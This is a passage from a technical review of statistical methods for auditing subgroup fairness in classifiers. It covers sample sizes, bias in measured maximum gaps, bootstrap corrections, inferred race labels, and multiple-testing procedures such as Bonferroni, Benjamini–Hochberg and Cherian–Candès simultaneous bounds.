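### How many samples are enough

These results show how many samples an auditor needs at the very least. To find a number that is certainly enough, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to every group. The chance that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the chances for the individual groups, a rule known as the union bound. With m sampled members in each group, that sum is at most 2|𝒢|e^(−2ε²m). Setting it equal to δ and adding up the members of all the groups gives a total of

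$$n = \frac{|\mathcal{G}|\,\ln(2|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table shows the result for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, rounding up the number of people in each group.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Members needed per group | Total sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 220 | 440 |
| 5 | 32 | 358 | 11,456 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 532 | 544,768 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 809 | 212 million |

Going from 2 groups to 262,144 less than quadruples the number of people needed in each group, because that number grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Almost all of the increase in the total sample comes from needing hundreds of people in every group.

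The totals assume that the auditor can sample the same number of people from each group. In a simple random sample, some groups would have too few people by chance, and with 18 attributes the auditor would need about a fifth more people to compensate. The reference rate adds almost no error when there are many groups, because the auditor estimates it from the whole sample.

A sample of 212 million people is enough to estimate each group's rate to within 0.1. Distinguishing a max gap of zero from a max gap of 0.1 requires estimates to within 0.05, which takes four times as many people, or about 850 million. For 18 attributes, the number of people needed for a reliable test is therefore somewhere between 89 million and 850 million. Both figures grow in proportion to |𝒢| log |𝒢| / ε².

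Adding broader groups to the list requires very few extra samples. Eighteen attributes give 387 million conjunctions, but every conjunction that leaves an attribute open contains at least two full combinations, so it has at least twice as many people in the sample. Its rate is therefore much less likely to be off by 0.1, and including all of these groups barely changes the total.

### Unequal groups

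If the smallest group has a share p of the population, the two-worlds argument shows that a simple random sample needs at least on the order of 1/(pε²) samples. This minimum is lowest when the groups are equal in size, because p can't exceed 1/|𝒢|.

Suppose 20% of people have each of ten independent attributes. About one person in 9.8 million has all ten, so an auditor would have to sample about 1.8 billion people to expect 185 members of that group. With 18 such attributes, one person in 3.8 trillion has all of them, so the world's population would probably not include anyone who does.

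An auditor who can recruit people by group can avoid this waste by taking the same number from each, provided that each group has enough members. The total sample needed is then the same as when the groups are equal in size, but the auditor still needs people from every group. Choosing which people to query the classifier about doesn't remove the problem either. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* studies auditors who choose their queries to learn how a classifier's decisions compare across groups. It proves that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the DS dimension of the possible comparisons. The DS dimension is similar to the VC dimension, but applies to questions with more than two answers.

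### Why size-weighted gaps need so much less data

Kearns and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They write that d protected attributes define 2ᵈ groups, and that a dataset of order d/ε² is enough to estimate an expectation for every group to within ε. For 18 attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the union bound gives 809 people in total, while the table above gives 809 per group.

Both results are correct, but they concern different quantities. The expectations in Kearns and colleagues' result are averages over the whole population, such as the share of all people who belong to a group and are selected. Everyone in the sample helps to estimate that share, because non-members count as zeros. To get the group's selection rate, the auditor has to divide that share by the group's share of the population, which magnifies any error by a factor of 262,144 if the group is one person in 262,144.

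The size-weighted gap avoids the division. If D = 1 means that the classifier selects a person and b is the overall selection rate, the size-weighted gap of group g is

$$\big|\Pr[D=1,\ g(x)=1] - b\,\Pr[g(x)=1]\big|,$$

which uses only averages over the whole population.

Kearns and colleagues prove that a sample can measure all of these gaps at once, a property known as uniform convergence. For a fixed classifier and a collection of groups with VC dimension v, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In a sample of m people, the error of every size-weighted gap is at most on the order of

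$$\sqrt{\frac{v\log m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Estimating the largest gap to within ε therefore takes about v/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the auditor also uses the same data to choose the classifier, the VC dimension of the set of possible classifiers has to be added to v.

The theorem covers infinite collections of groups, for which a simple union bound would be useless. It works because many different groups contain exactly the same people from the sample. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a collection with VC dimension v can pick out at most about mᵛ of the 2ᵐ subsets of m people. The logarithm of mᵛ is the v log m term in the formula. The published proof applies this to the share of people who are both selected and in the group. The same argument can handle the group's share and the overall selection rate.

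For a finite collection of subgroups, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size. If the overall selection rate is known, about 470,000 people are enough to measure the size-weighted gaps of all 387 million conjunctions to within 0.005, which is accurate enough to be useful when the limit γ is 0.01. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is also sample-efficient, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* says, because it is a rescaled size-weighted gap.

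However, a size-weighted gap never exceeds the group's share, so for any group with a share of 0.5% or less, an auditor could report zero without collecting any data and still be within 0.005 of the truth. Much of the reduction in sample size comes from not having to estimate the gaps for these small groups.

### Does the theorem cover unweighted gaps?

The theorem is only about size-weighted gaps, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite it as proof that on the order of |𝒢|/ε² samples are enough to estimate the ordinary max gap. If that were right, it would match their lower bound exactly.

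To apply the theorem to unweighted gaps, one can convert them to size-weighted gaps. When all groups have the same size, an unweighted gap of ε is a size-weighted gap of ε/|𝒢|, so the auditor has to measure the size-weighted gaps to within ε/|𝒢|. At that accuracy, the theorem gives a sample size of order |𝒢|²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 18 attributes and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 trillion people.

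Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each group separately gives a much better bound of |𝒢| log |𝒢| / ε² samples. The logarithm is necessary, because the argument with a randomly chosen unusual group also requires it. The upper bound that Monteiro Paes and colleagues state is therefore slightly too low and needs a different justification. Their lower bound is unaffected because it does not depend on the theorem.

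### Counting every possible group

So far the auditor has chosen a list or a structured collection of groups. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, instead include every possible group, even those that no protected attribute defines, because they wanted a measure that works without demographic data.

Each person has a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which measures how badly the model did for that person. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Each group g has a weight w(g), also between 0 and 1. The maximum weighted loss discrepancy is

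$$\mathrm{MWLD}(w) = \max_{g}\; w(g)\,\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g=1] - \mathbb{E}[\ell]\big|.$$

The weights determine the fairness metric. An ordinary max gap uses a weight of 1 for listed groups and 0 for all others. Kearns and colleagues' definition weights each group in a structured collection by its share of the population.

Khani and colleagues prove that if every nonempty group has a weight of 1, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap from a finite sample. For example, one model might never make a mistake, so no group has a gap, while another makes a mistake for one person in 100 million. The people the second model gets wrong form a group with an error rate of 1, so its largest gap is almost 1. A random sample of a million people has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case the data look the same for both models. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem,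 because for any sample size, mistakes can be rare enough to be missed.

The published proof extends this to models that already make mistakes. It adds two very rare kinds of people to the population, one with a loss of 0 and one with a loss of 1. Whatever the average loss is, at least one of these two losses differs from it by 0.5 or more.

### Weights between zero and full size

Khani and colleagues then let the weight shrink with the group. If α is a group's share of the population, its weight is αᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. Setting k = 1 gives full size weighting, and a smaller k gives small groups more weight. For any k above 0, they prove that a sample of order

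$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{\,2+2/k}}$$

is enough to estimate the maximum over all groups to within ε.

In the proof, the auditor can ignore small groups. A group with share α has a weighted gap of at most αᵏ, so leaving out groups with a share below ε^(1/k) changes the answer by at most ε. For ε = 0.1, these are groups below 10% when k = 1 and below 1% when k = 1/2. Larger groups have enough members in the sample for reliable estimates.

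Although there are still infinitely many large groups, the one with the largest weighted gap in the sample always consists of the people with the highest losses or those with the lowest. A computer can find it quickly by sorting n people by loss and checking about 2n candidates. Searching every possible group is therefore much easier than searching only the conjunctions, where the worst group has to fit a definition based on protected attributes.

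The table compares three values of k. The first two rows give sample sizes for ε = 0.1, and the second includes the constant from the proof, with δ = 0.05. The other rows show how large a group's gap can be when the metric equals 0.1.

| | k = 1 | k = 1/2 | k = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/ε^(2+2/k) | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Sample size with the proof's constant | 6.4 million | 640 million | 6.4 trillion |
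| Largest gap for a group of 50% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Largest gap for a group of 10% | Any | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Largest gap for a group of 1% | Any | Any | 0.32 |
| Largest gap for a group of 0.1% | Any | Any | 0.56 |

Going from k = 1 to k = 1/2 multiplies the guaranteed sample size by 100, but it limits the gap to 0.45 for a group that makes up 5% of the population, whereas k = 1 sets no limit for that group. Neither choice limits the gap for a group of 1% unless the metric is below 0.1.

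These sample sizes are enough but may be far larger than necessary. When the loss only records whether a prediction was wrong and k = 1, the maximum over all groups is e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate. An auditor can estimate this maximum to within 0.1 from 185 people.

In 2019, Khani and colleagues trained logistic regression models on four standard datasets covering crime, income, credit and reoffending. The metric differed more between the training and test data when k was smaller, as their theorem predicts. This supports the theorem only weakly, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, whatever the metric.

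### The case for the square root

For a fixed list of groups, only k = 1/2 makes a single limit on the weighted gap about equally strict, relative to the noise, for groups of every size. In a sample of n people, a group with share p has about pn members, so the typical error in its rate is at most about 1/(2√(pn)). Multiplying by √p gives 1/(2√n), which doesn't depend on the group's size. The weighted gaps are noisiest for large groups when k = 1 and for small groups when k is below 1/2. A single limit has to allow for the noisiest groups, which makes it looser than necessary for the rest.

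Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a list of 262,144 groups of various sizes and δ = 0.05, about 81,000 people are enough to measure every square-root-weighted gap to within 0.01. This calculation ignores chance variation in how many members of each group enter the sample. The unweighted gap is then accurate to within 0.014 for a group that is half the population, 0.032 for a group that is 10%, and 0.1 for a group that is 1%. For a group that makes up only one in 262,144 people, the sample still gives no useful estimate of the gap.

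Khani and colleagues also show that when k = 1/2, the maximum over all groups can't exceed the standard deviation of the loss, which measures how much the loss varies from person to person. An auditor can estimate the standard deviation to within 0.1 from 739 people, without knowing anyone's demographic group.

This limit is easy to compute but often weak. If a model is wrong for 10% of people, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the limit guarantees only that the gap for a group containing 10% of people is at most 0.95. It has to be that loose because it also covers the group of everyone the model got wrong, whose gap is 0.9.

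To exclude such groups, Khani and colleagues first average the loss over everyone with the same protected attributes, then take the variance of those averages. This requires demographic data, and the number of people needed again grows with the number of groups. If the attributes have T possible combinations, the error bound shrinks as √(T/n) instead of √(1/n), so the same accuracy takes roughly T times as many people. T is 400 for two attributes with 20 values each, and 262,144 for 18 yes-or-no attributes.

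## Why does the measured maximum differ from the true one?

An auditor usually estimates the max gap by calculating each group's rate in a sample and putting those rates into the metric's formula. This plug-in estimate tends to be too high, even if each group's sample rate is right on average. By chance, some groups' sample rates are too high and others too low, and the estimate uses whichever rate ends up furthest from the reference.

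Suppose a classifier selects exactly half of every group, and an auditor samples 50 people from each of 100 groups. The true max gap is zero. The number selected in a group averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so about 20 of the 100 groups will have a measured gap of 0.1 or more. The largest measured gap will average 0.19.

### Why the error points upwards

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function, such as the absolute value, is at least the function of the average. If a group's true rate is 0.5 and its sample rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the signed errors average to zero, but the absolute gap is 0.1 either way. For this reason alone, a single fair group of 50 people has an average measured gap of 0.056.

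In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained 50 models at each of four sample sizes to predict people's occupations from their biographies. A sample of 10,000 biographies contained 51 female surgeons, only about 15 of them in the test data. In most of the small samples, the models recognised a smaller share of female surgeons than of male ones, but in some they recognised a larger share. An absolute gap would count both results as unfairness. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the models, because each was trained on a different sample.

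Taking a maximum adds to the problem. Let r̂_g be the sample rate of group g, r_g its true rate, r₀ the reference rate and g* the group with the largest true gap. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g |\hat r_g - r_0|\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,|\hat r_{g^*} - r_0| \;\ge\; |r_{g^*} - r_0| = \max_g |r_g - r_0|.$$

The first inequality holds because, in any sample, the largest gap is at least as large as the gap for g*. The second follows from Jensen's inequality. The argument assumes that the reference is known, but Lum and colleagues point out that a similar one works when the reference is the mean of the sample rates.

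The measured maximum is right on average only if the truly most extreme group has the largest measured gap in every sample. This follows from a result in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) about the largest of several averages, which carries over to gaps if each group enters twice, once for each direction. In the loan example, if the 1,000 applicants were a random sample, group C's gap of 0.21 would almost always exceed group A's 0.09, so the upward bias would be tiny. The bias is largest when all the groups are alike, so the metric overstates the gap most for the fairest classifiers.

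The largest measured gap can also belong to the wrong group. If one of the 100 groups had a true gap of 0.1 and the rest had none, that group would show the largest gap in only about one sample in ten. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* found similar instability in US census survey data, with about a dozen combinations of race and sex and a median of 161 people in each. It compared pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, which also affected the records sampled. The combination with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs in 58.4% of pairs.

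### How the error depends on the groups

The table shows the average largest gap for a perfectly fair classifier with a selection rate of 0.5.

| Number of groups | 50 people per group | 500 per group | 5,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.077 | 0.024 |

With K groups of m people each, the average can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K)}{2m}},$$

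which is 0.23 for 100 groups of 50. Multiplying the number of groups by ten adds a few percentage points at most, provided that each group keeps the same number of people. Dividing the size of each group by ten roughly triples the error. In practice, an auditor who adds an attribute to a fixed sample does both at once, getting more groups with fewer people in each.

This makes raw maxima misleading when an auditor compares attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model checked on 15 age groups and 40 languages. Suppose there are 5,000 people, split evenly among the groups for each attribute, and the classifier's true selection rate is one half for every group. The largest measured gap will average about 0.06 for age and 0.11 for language. An auditor who ranked the attributes by their maxima would focus on language, although the true gap is zero for both.

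The size of the groups matters as well as their number. With ten groups of 500 people each, the largest measured gap would average about 0.04. With five groups, one of which has only ten members, it would average at least 0.12, because the smallest group's gap alone averages that much. Similarly, if two lenders use the same fair model, the one with the smaller test sample will tend to report the larger gap.

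### The 2022 simulations

Lum and colleagues (2022) tested six ways of summarising a list of group rates: the max-min difference, the max-min ratio, the largest deviation from the mean, the average absolute deviation, the variance between groups, and the generalised entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality. In their simulations, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups. They spaced the groups' true rates equally between a lower limit and 0.9, and tried several lower limits, including 0.9 itself, which makes all the groups equal. Across 1,000 repetitions, all six summaries were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

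For the variance, the size of the error has an exact formula. If Y₁, …, Y_K are the sample rates, μ₁, …, μ_K the true rates, and σ_k² the sampling variance of Y_k, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

The correction estimates each σ_k² as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k, where n_k is the number of people in the group, and subtracts the average of these estimates from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 and a true rate of 0.8 in every group, the noise term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The true variance is zero, but the uncorrected variance averages 0.0032, while the corrected estimates centre on zero.

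### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

An auditor also needs an error margin, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. The auditor repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, recalculates the summary for each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This works badly for summaries of how much groups differ. The sample rates are already more spread out than the true rates, and resampling spreads them out again. For a group of n people with a true rate of μ, the variance of a resampled rate Y* is

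$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^*) = \frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n} - \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2},$$

almost twice the variance of the original sample rate. With a rate of 0.8 and 50 people, it is 0.0063 instead of 0.0032. The single correction removes only about half of this noise, so the bootstrap interval sits too high even for the corrected variance.

The maximum has the same problem. For the fair classifier with 100 groups of 50, the largest gap averages 0.19 in the original sample and about 0.27 in the bootstrap samples, which is even further from the true value of zero.

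Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of noise from each bootstrap result, using the formula above with Y* in place of μ. They call this the double-corrected variance estimator. They tested it with 5,000 people in 100 groups, which either had 50 members each or ranged in size from 10 to 90. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

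| Scenario | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary intervals never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues tested only this "percentile" version of the bootstrap, and they suggest trying others in future work. Their correction also works poorly for the smallest groups, whose rates are the noisiest. If a group has one member, its sample rate is either 0 or 1, so Y(1 − Y) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing.

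### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues then applied the estimator to the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and its predictions were correct for 87.3% of the rest. They looked at five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of race and age.

Some of these groups are tiny. White people made up 86% of the test data, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and people over 85 0.1%, or about 15 individuals. The true positive rate uses only the people in each group who earned more than $50,000, so its samples are even smaller.

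Without correction, the 95% intervals for the variance in true positive rates lay above zero for both race and age, which looked like strong evidence of a disparity. With the double correction, both intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out that the model treated the groups equally. They don't show that it did, since a real disparity affecting the few high earners in a small group would be very hard to detect.

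Later work suggests that the lesson has not become standard practice. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that fairness metrics are still usually reported as single numbers, and that ignoring estimation error also leads people to overlook small but real disparities in large groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that training methods can fit the noise too.

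### Can the maximum be corrected too?

The double correction applies to the variance between groups, not to the max gap, and the two can be very different. If 99 groups have a rate of 0.8 and one has a rate of 0.3, the variance is 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 0.05), while the max gap is 0.495. Even a perfectly estimated variance can therefore be small when one group's rate is far below the others.

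No similar formula exists for the maximum, because its bias depends on the unknown true rates. With 100 groups of 50 people, subtracting 0.19 from the measured maximum would be right on average if the classifier were fair. But if the classifier selected half the people overall and rejected one group entirely, the sample would correctly show a gap of about 0.5, and the subtraction would reduce it to 0.31. Van Hasselt cites proofs that, for normal distributions and many others, no estimator of the largest mean is unbiased for all possible true means.

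Splitting the data removes the upward bias. The auditor uses one half to choose the group with the largest gap and note its direction, then measures the gap in that direction on the other half. For a fair classifier, the result averages zero. Otherwise it tends to be too low, because the auditor sometimes picks the wrong group. With 100 groups of 50 and a single true gap of 0.1, the auditor would pick the right group less than one time in ten, so the estimate would average less than 0.01. Van Hasselt shows that this downward bias can be larger than the upward bias it replaces. The next section covers another approach, intervals that hold for all groups at once.

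### When the estimate is too low

The inequality above assumes that every group has a sample rate. If the worst-treated group is missing from the sample, the plug-in maximum covers only the others. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

More often, the group is present but the auditor drops it for being too small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, includes a group in its selection rates only if the group has at least 100 test records. For error rates, it also requires at least 30 people with a positive label and 30 with a negative one. If 5% of a group of 500 had a positive label, the group would have only 25 positives, so the study would exclude its error rates.

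Such a rule reduces the upward bias from noise, but it can hide the largest true gap, and the two errors may not cancel out. The rule also leaves some noise. In hospital data on diabetes, the same study compared true positive rates for racial groups with 43 and 31 positive records, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. Repeated records from one patient carry less information than records from different people. Of 60 pass-or-fail verdicts in the study, 17 had bootstrap intervals that contained the pass mark of 0.05, so sampling error alone was enough to leave those verdicts uncertain.

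Local demographics can affect which groups are left out. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that American Indian and Alaska Native people make up about 2.9% of the US population. They would meet New York City's 2% threshold for hiring audits in a nationally representative sample, but might not in one city's applicant pool. The paper suggests using interviews and other qualitative evidence for groups too small for statistical analysis. People whose group is unknown are also left out of the rates. New York's rule requires auditors to report how many there are, a requirement that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added to the final version (DCWP, 2023).

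### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that each person's group is known, but records contain mistakes, which distort the measured gap most for small groups. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 people belong to a minority, and the classifier selects half the population but nobody from the minority. The records correctly identify 900 of the minority's members and wrongly include 1% of everyone else, which is 990 people. The records are 98.9% accurate, but most of the people they list as minority members don't belong to the minority. The measured gap is therefore about 0.24, less than half the true gap of 0.5.

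More data would not help, because the sample rate would still converge to the rate among people labelled as members. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive a more general result for regressions, in which the estimate for each recorded group is a weighted mixture of the true effects for all the groups. This mixing pulls disparities towards the majority even when the labels look accurate overall.

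Many auditors have no record of people's race and have to infer it. US lenders, for example, generally aren't allowed to collect it for loans other than mortgages. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. An auditor can then assign each person to one group, or count each person partly in every group in proportion to the probabilities.

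Assigning people to groups can make a gap look larger if the people assigned to a group are not typical of it. In the loan example, group C has 200 applicants and a selection rate of 0.20. Suppose half of them live in segregated neighbourhoods and have a rate of 0.10, while the others have a rate of 0.30. If only the first half are assigned to group C, the measured gap is 0.31 instead of 0.21. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found this kind of overestimate in mortgage data, where race, income and loan outcomes all varied by location. The size of the overestimate also depended on the probability the auditor required to assign someone to a group. *ℓBISG* (2026) finds that the simpler rule of assigning each person to their most likely group also gives a biased disparity, however large the sample. Under that rule, a small group that is never anyone's most likely group would have no members.

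Proportional counting tended to underestimate the disparity in the mortgage data. In an extreme case, 100 people each have a 50% chance of belonging to a minority, 50 of them do, and a lender rejects those 50 and accepts everyone else. Each person counts half towards each group, so both groups get a selection rate of 50% and the measured gap is zero. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) states that this estimator is biased whenever decisions still depend on race among people assigned the same probability.

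### How large can the error from inferred groups be?

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, worked out the bias of proportional counting for error rates as well as selection rates. For a group's false negative rate, it converges to

$$\frac{(1-\nu_W)\,\nu\,\varepsilon - \nu_W(1-\nu)\,\varepsilon'}{q}.$$

Here ν is the overall false negative rate, ν_W is the group's rate estimated from the probabilities, and q is the group's share of people with a positive label. The average error in the group probabilities is ε among people the classifier wrongly rejected and ε′ among those it correctly accepted.

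In the loan example, group C makes up 10% of the people who would repay, and its false negative rate is 0.50, compared with 0.32 overall. If the estimated probabilities of belonging to C average 0.02 too low for those wrongly rejected but are correct for those accepted, the estimated rate is 0.466, or 3.4 percentage points below the true rate. Because the estimate divides by q, the same error changes the rate more for smaller groups.

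An auditor can't observe ε and ε′ without knowing people's true groups. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of error rates. If ε and ε′ have the same sign, the bias is at most (1 + ν_W) times the relative error in the group's estimated share of people with a positive label. In the example, that error is 6.4%, so the bias is at most 0.094.

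In their simulations, with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, sampling error was usually larger than this bias, but larger samples reduced only the sampling error. The inferred probabilities are also worst for the groups with the least data. Wastvedt and colleagues cite results on how often BISG gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of membership than a randomly chosen outsider. It did so 93% to 95% of the time for the four largest US groups, 77% for multiracial people and 61% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, compared with 50% for guessing.

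Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to a model based on an existing osteoporosis risk score, with 100,000 women in the test data. If errors in the group probabilities were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates between racial groups remained even when the assumed errors were large. If the probabilities had a 20% relative error that was perfectly correlated with the model's mistakes, the ranges for all four groups overlapped, though the researchers consider this scenario unlikely. They left out Asian American and Pacific Islander women and multiracial women because they could not find accurate figures for how common osteoporosis is in those groups.

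More recently, Xin and colleagues confirmed that using inferred rather than self-reported race can make a disparity look smaller or larger, depending on the comparison. They linked self-reported race in North Carolina voter records to car insurance premiums by postcode. Errors in inferred race varied with each area's racial make-up and economic conditions, and were still related to premiums after the usual statistical controls.

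Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give an upper limit that needs no assumption about the direction of the errors. Their measure is the group's share of the population times the difference between its average predicted probability and its actual rate of positive outcomes. The true value for a group is at most the value measured on the inferred group, plus

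$$\min\!\Big(e,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\cdot e}\,\Big),$$

where e is the share of people whose membership the method gets wrong and MSE is the model's mean squared prediction error. Taking the largest such total over all groups limits the worst case. As with other size-weighted measures, the limit is of little use for small groups: even a method that assigns nobody to a group with a 2% share gives a limit of at most 0.02.

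## Can statistical tests separate real gaps from noise?

A statistical test can show that a measured gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, but an auditor who tests many groups will probably get false alarms. The usual test calculates a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true gap were zero. If the p-value is below 5%, the auditor calls the gap significant. For one fairly treated group, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. For 58 such groups with independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁸, or about 95%, and the auditor should expect about three on average.

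The simplest remedy for this multiple testing problem is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 58 groups, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/58, or about 0.09%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect. If a classifier selects half the population, a measured gap of 0.10 in a group of 100 people is significant in a single test. With 58 tests, the gap has to be about 0.17.

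The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap. "Black women" and "Black women under 25" share members, so sampling error tends to shift their measured rates in the same direction. This makes at least one false alarm less likely than if the two tests were independent.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this overlap. Let ε(G) be the signed gap of group G, which is its true rate minus the reference, and let ε̂(G) be the gap in the audit data. They want a lower bound on every group's gap, with a 5% chance that any of the bounds is wrong. Upper bounds work the same way.

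An auditor could use the bootstrap to estimate the likely size of the largest error, the maximum of ε̂(G) − ε(G) over all groups. The auditor would then find the value that this error exceeds only 5% of the time and subtract it from every measured gap.

The bootstrap fails when groups are small. If a group has one member in the data, every bootstrap sample either omits that person, so the group has no rate, or reproduces the original rate exactly, so the estimate looks free of error. Even if the bootstrap worked, it would give every group the same margin, determined by the smallest groups. If the rate in a group of ten can easily be off by 0.3, a group of 5,000 would also get a margin of at least 0.3.

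Cherian and Candès therefore multiply the error in each group's measured rate by the group's share of the population and by its share of the sample. Each rate is a fraction with the group's share as its denominator, so multiplying by both shares clears the denominators of the true and measured rates. The result depends only on averages over the whole population, which are stable even when the group is tiny. Size-weighted gaps are easy to estimate for the same reason.

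The auditor then has to undo the multiplication to bound the gap itself. If t is the 95th percentile of the largest multiplied error and p is the group's share of the sample, the lower bound is ε̂(G) − t/p². The margin, t/p², grows quickly as groups get smaller. If it is 0.02 for a group that makes up half the sample, it is 0.5 for a tenth of the sample and 2 for a twentieth, although no gap can exceed 1.

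The ideal margin would grow only as 1/√p, like the typical error in a group's rate. Cherian and Candès get this by dividing each multiplied error by a scaling factor before taking the maximum:

$$s(G) = \max(p,\ p_*)^{3/2}\,\hat\sigma.$$

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the whole sample, and p\* is a threshold that the auditor sets, such as 1%. (A fuller version of the formula uses a separate standard deviation for each group, but Cherian and Candès advise against it because it can make the bounds less reliable in small samples.) The procedure is then:

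1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculate every group's gap.
2. For each group, take the change from the original gap, multiply it by the group's share in the original sample and in the new one, and divide by s(G).
3. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat this many times and let t be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. Give each group the lower bound ε̂(G) − t · s(G)/p².

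For groups above the threshold, the margin simplifies to tσ̂/√p. Below it, the margin grows as 1/p² again, because the bootstrap is unreliable for tiny groups without the extra width. The table illustrates both methods with p\* = 1%. It assumes that rescaling raises the margin for a group with half the population from 0.02 to 0.03, since tightening the bounds for small groups loosens them for the largest ones.

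| Group's share | Margin without rescaling | Margin with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 5% | Useless (above 1) | 0.09 |
| 1% | Useless | 0.21 |
| 0.5% | Useless | 0.85 |

Because Cherian and Candès resample only the errors, they also avoid the double counting of noise that Lum and colleagues found in percentile intervals.

They prove that the chance that all the bounds hold approaches exactly 95% as the sample grows, even for infinite collections of groups, provided that the VC dimension is finite. In a 2023 simulation with a target of 90%, the rescaled bounds all held in 84% of trials with 100 data points and in 88% with 1,600. With 1,600 points, rescaling also raised the share of low-error groups that the bounds could confirm as low-error from 38% to 74%.

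### Certifying and flagging

An auditor certifies a group by showing, with stated confidence, that its gap is small. Cherian and Candès treat a false certificate as the more serious mistake, because people would believe that a badly treated group is safe. They therefore require all certificates to be correct at once with a set probability, such as 95%. An auditor can certify a group at a tolerance of 0.05 only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

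An auditor who wants to certify only the max gap doesn't need simultaneous bounds. They can calculate an ordinary 95% upper limit on each group's absolute gap and report the largest limit. Whichever group has the largest true gap, its limit falls below that gap at most 5% of the time. The reported limit is at least as high as that group's limit, so it is a valid 95% upper limit on the max gap without any correction for multiple testing.

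For a perfectly fair classifier that selects half of every group, the measured maximum gap over 100 groups of 50 people averages 0.19, and adding the margin gives a limit of about 0.3. An audit of these 5,000 people therefore could not certify the classifier at any useful tolerance.

Flagging a group means reporting that its gap is large. Here Cherian and Candès accept some mistakes but use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values of m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k groups. The cutoff is therefore looser when there is evidence that the classifier treats many groups badly. With 58 groups and α = 10%, flagging only one group requires a p-value of at most 0.17%, the same as under Bonferroni at 10%, but 20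 groups can be flagged if each has a p-value of at most 3.4%.

If no group has a large gap, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging any group. A 10% limit on that rate then gives the same protection as Bonferroni at 10%. When there are real gaps, the limit is more lenient than Bonferroni, but it doesn't show which flags are false.

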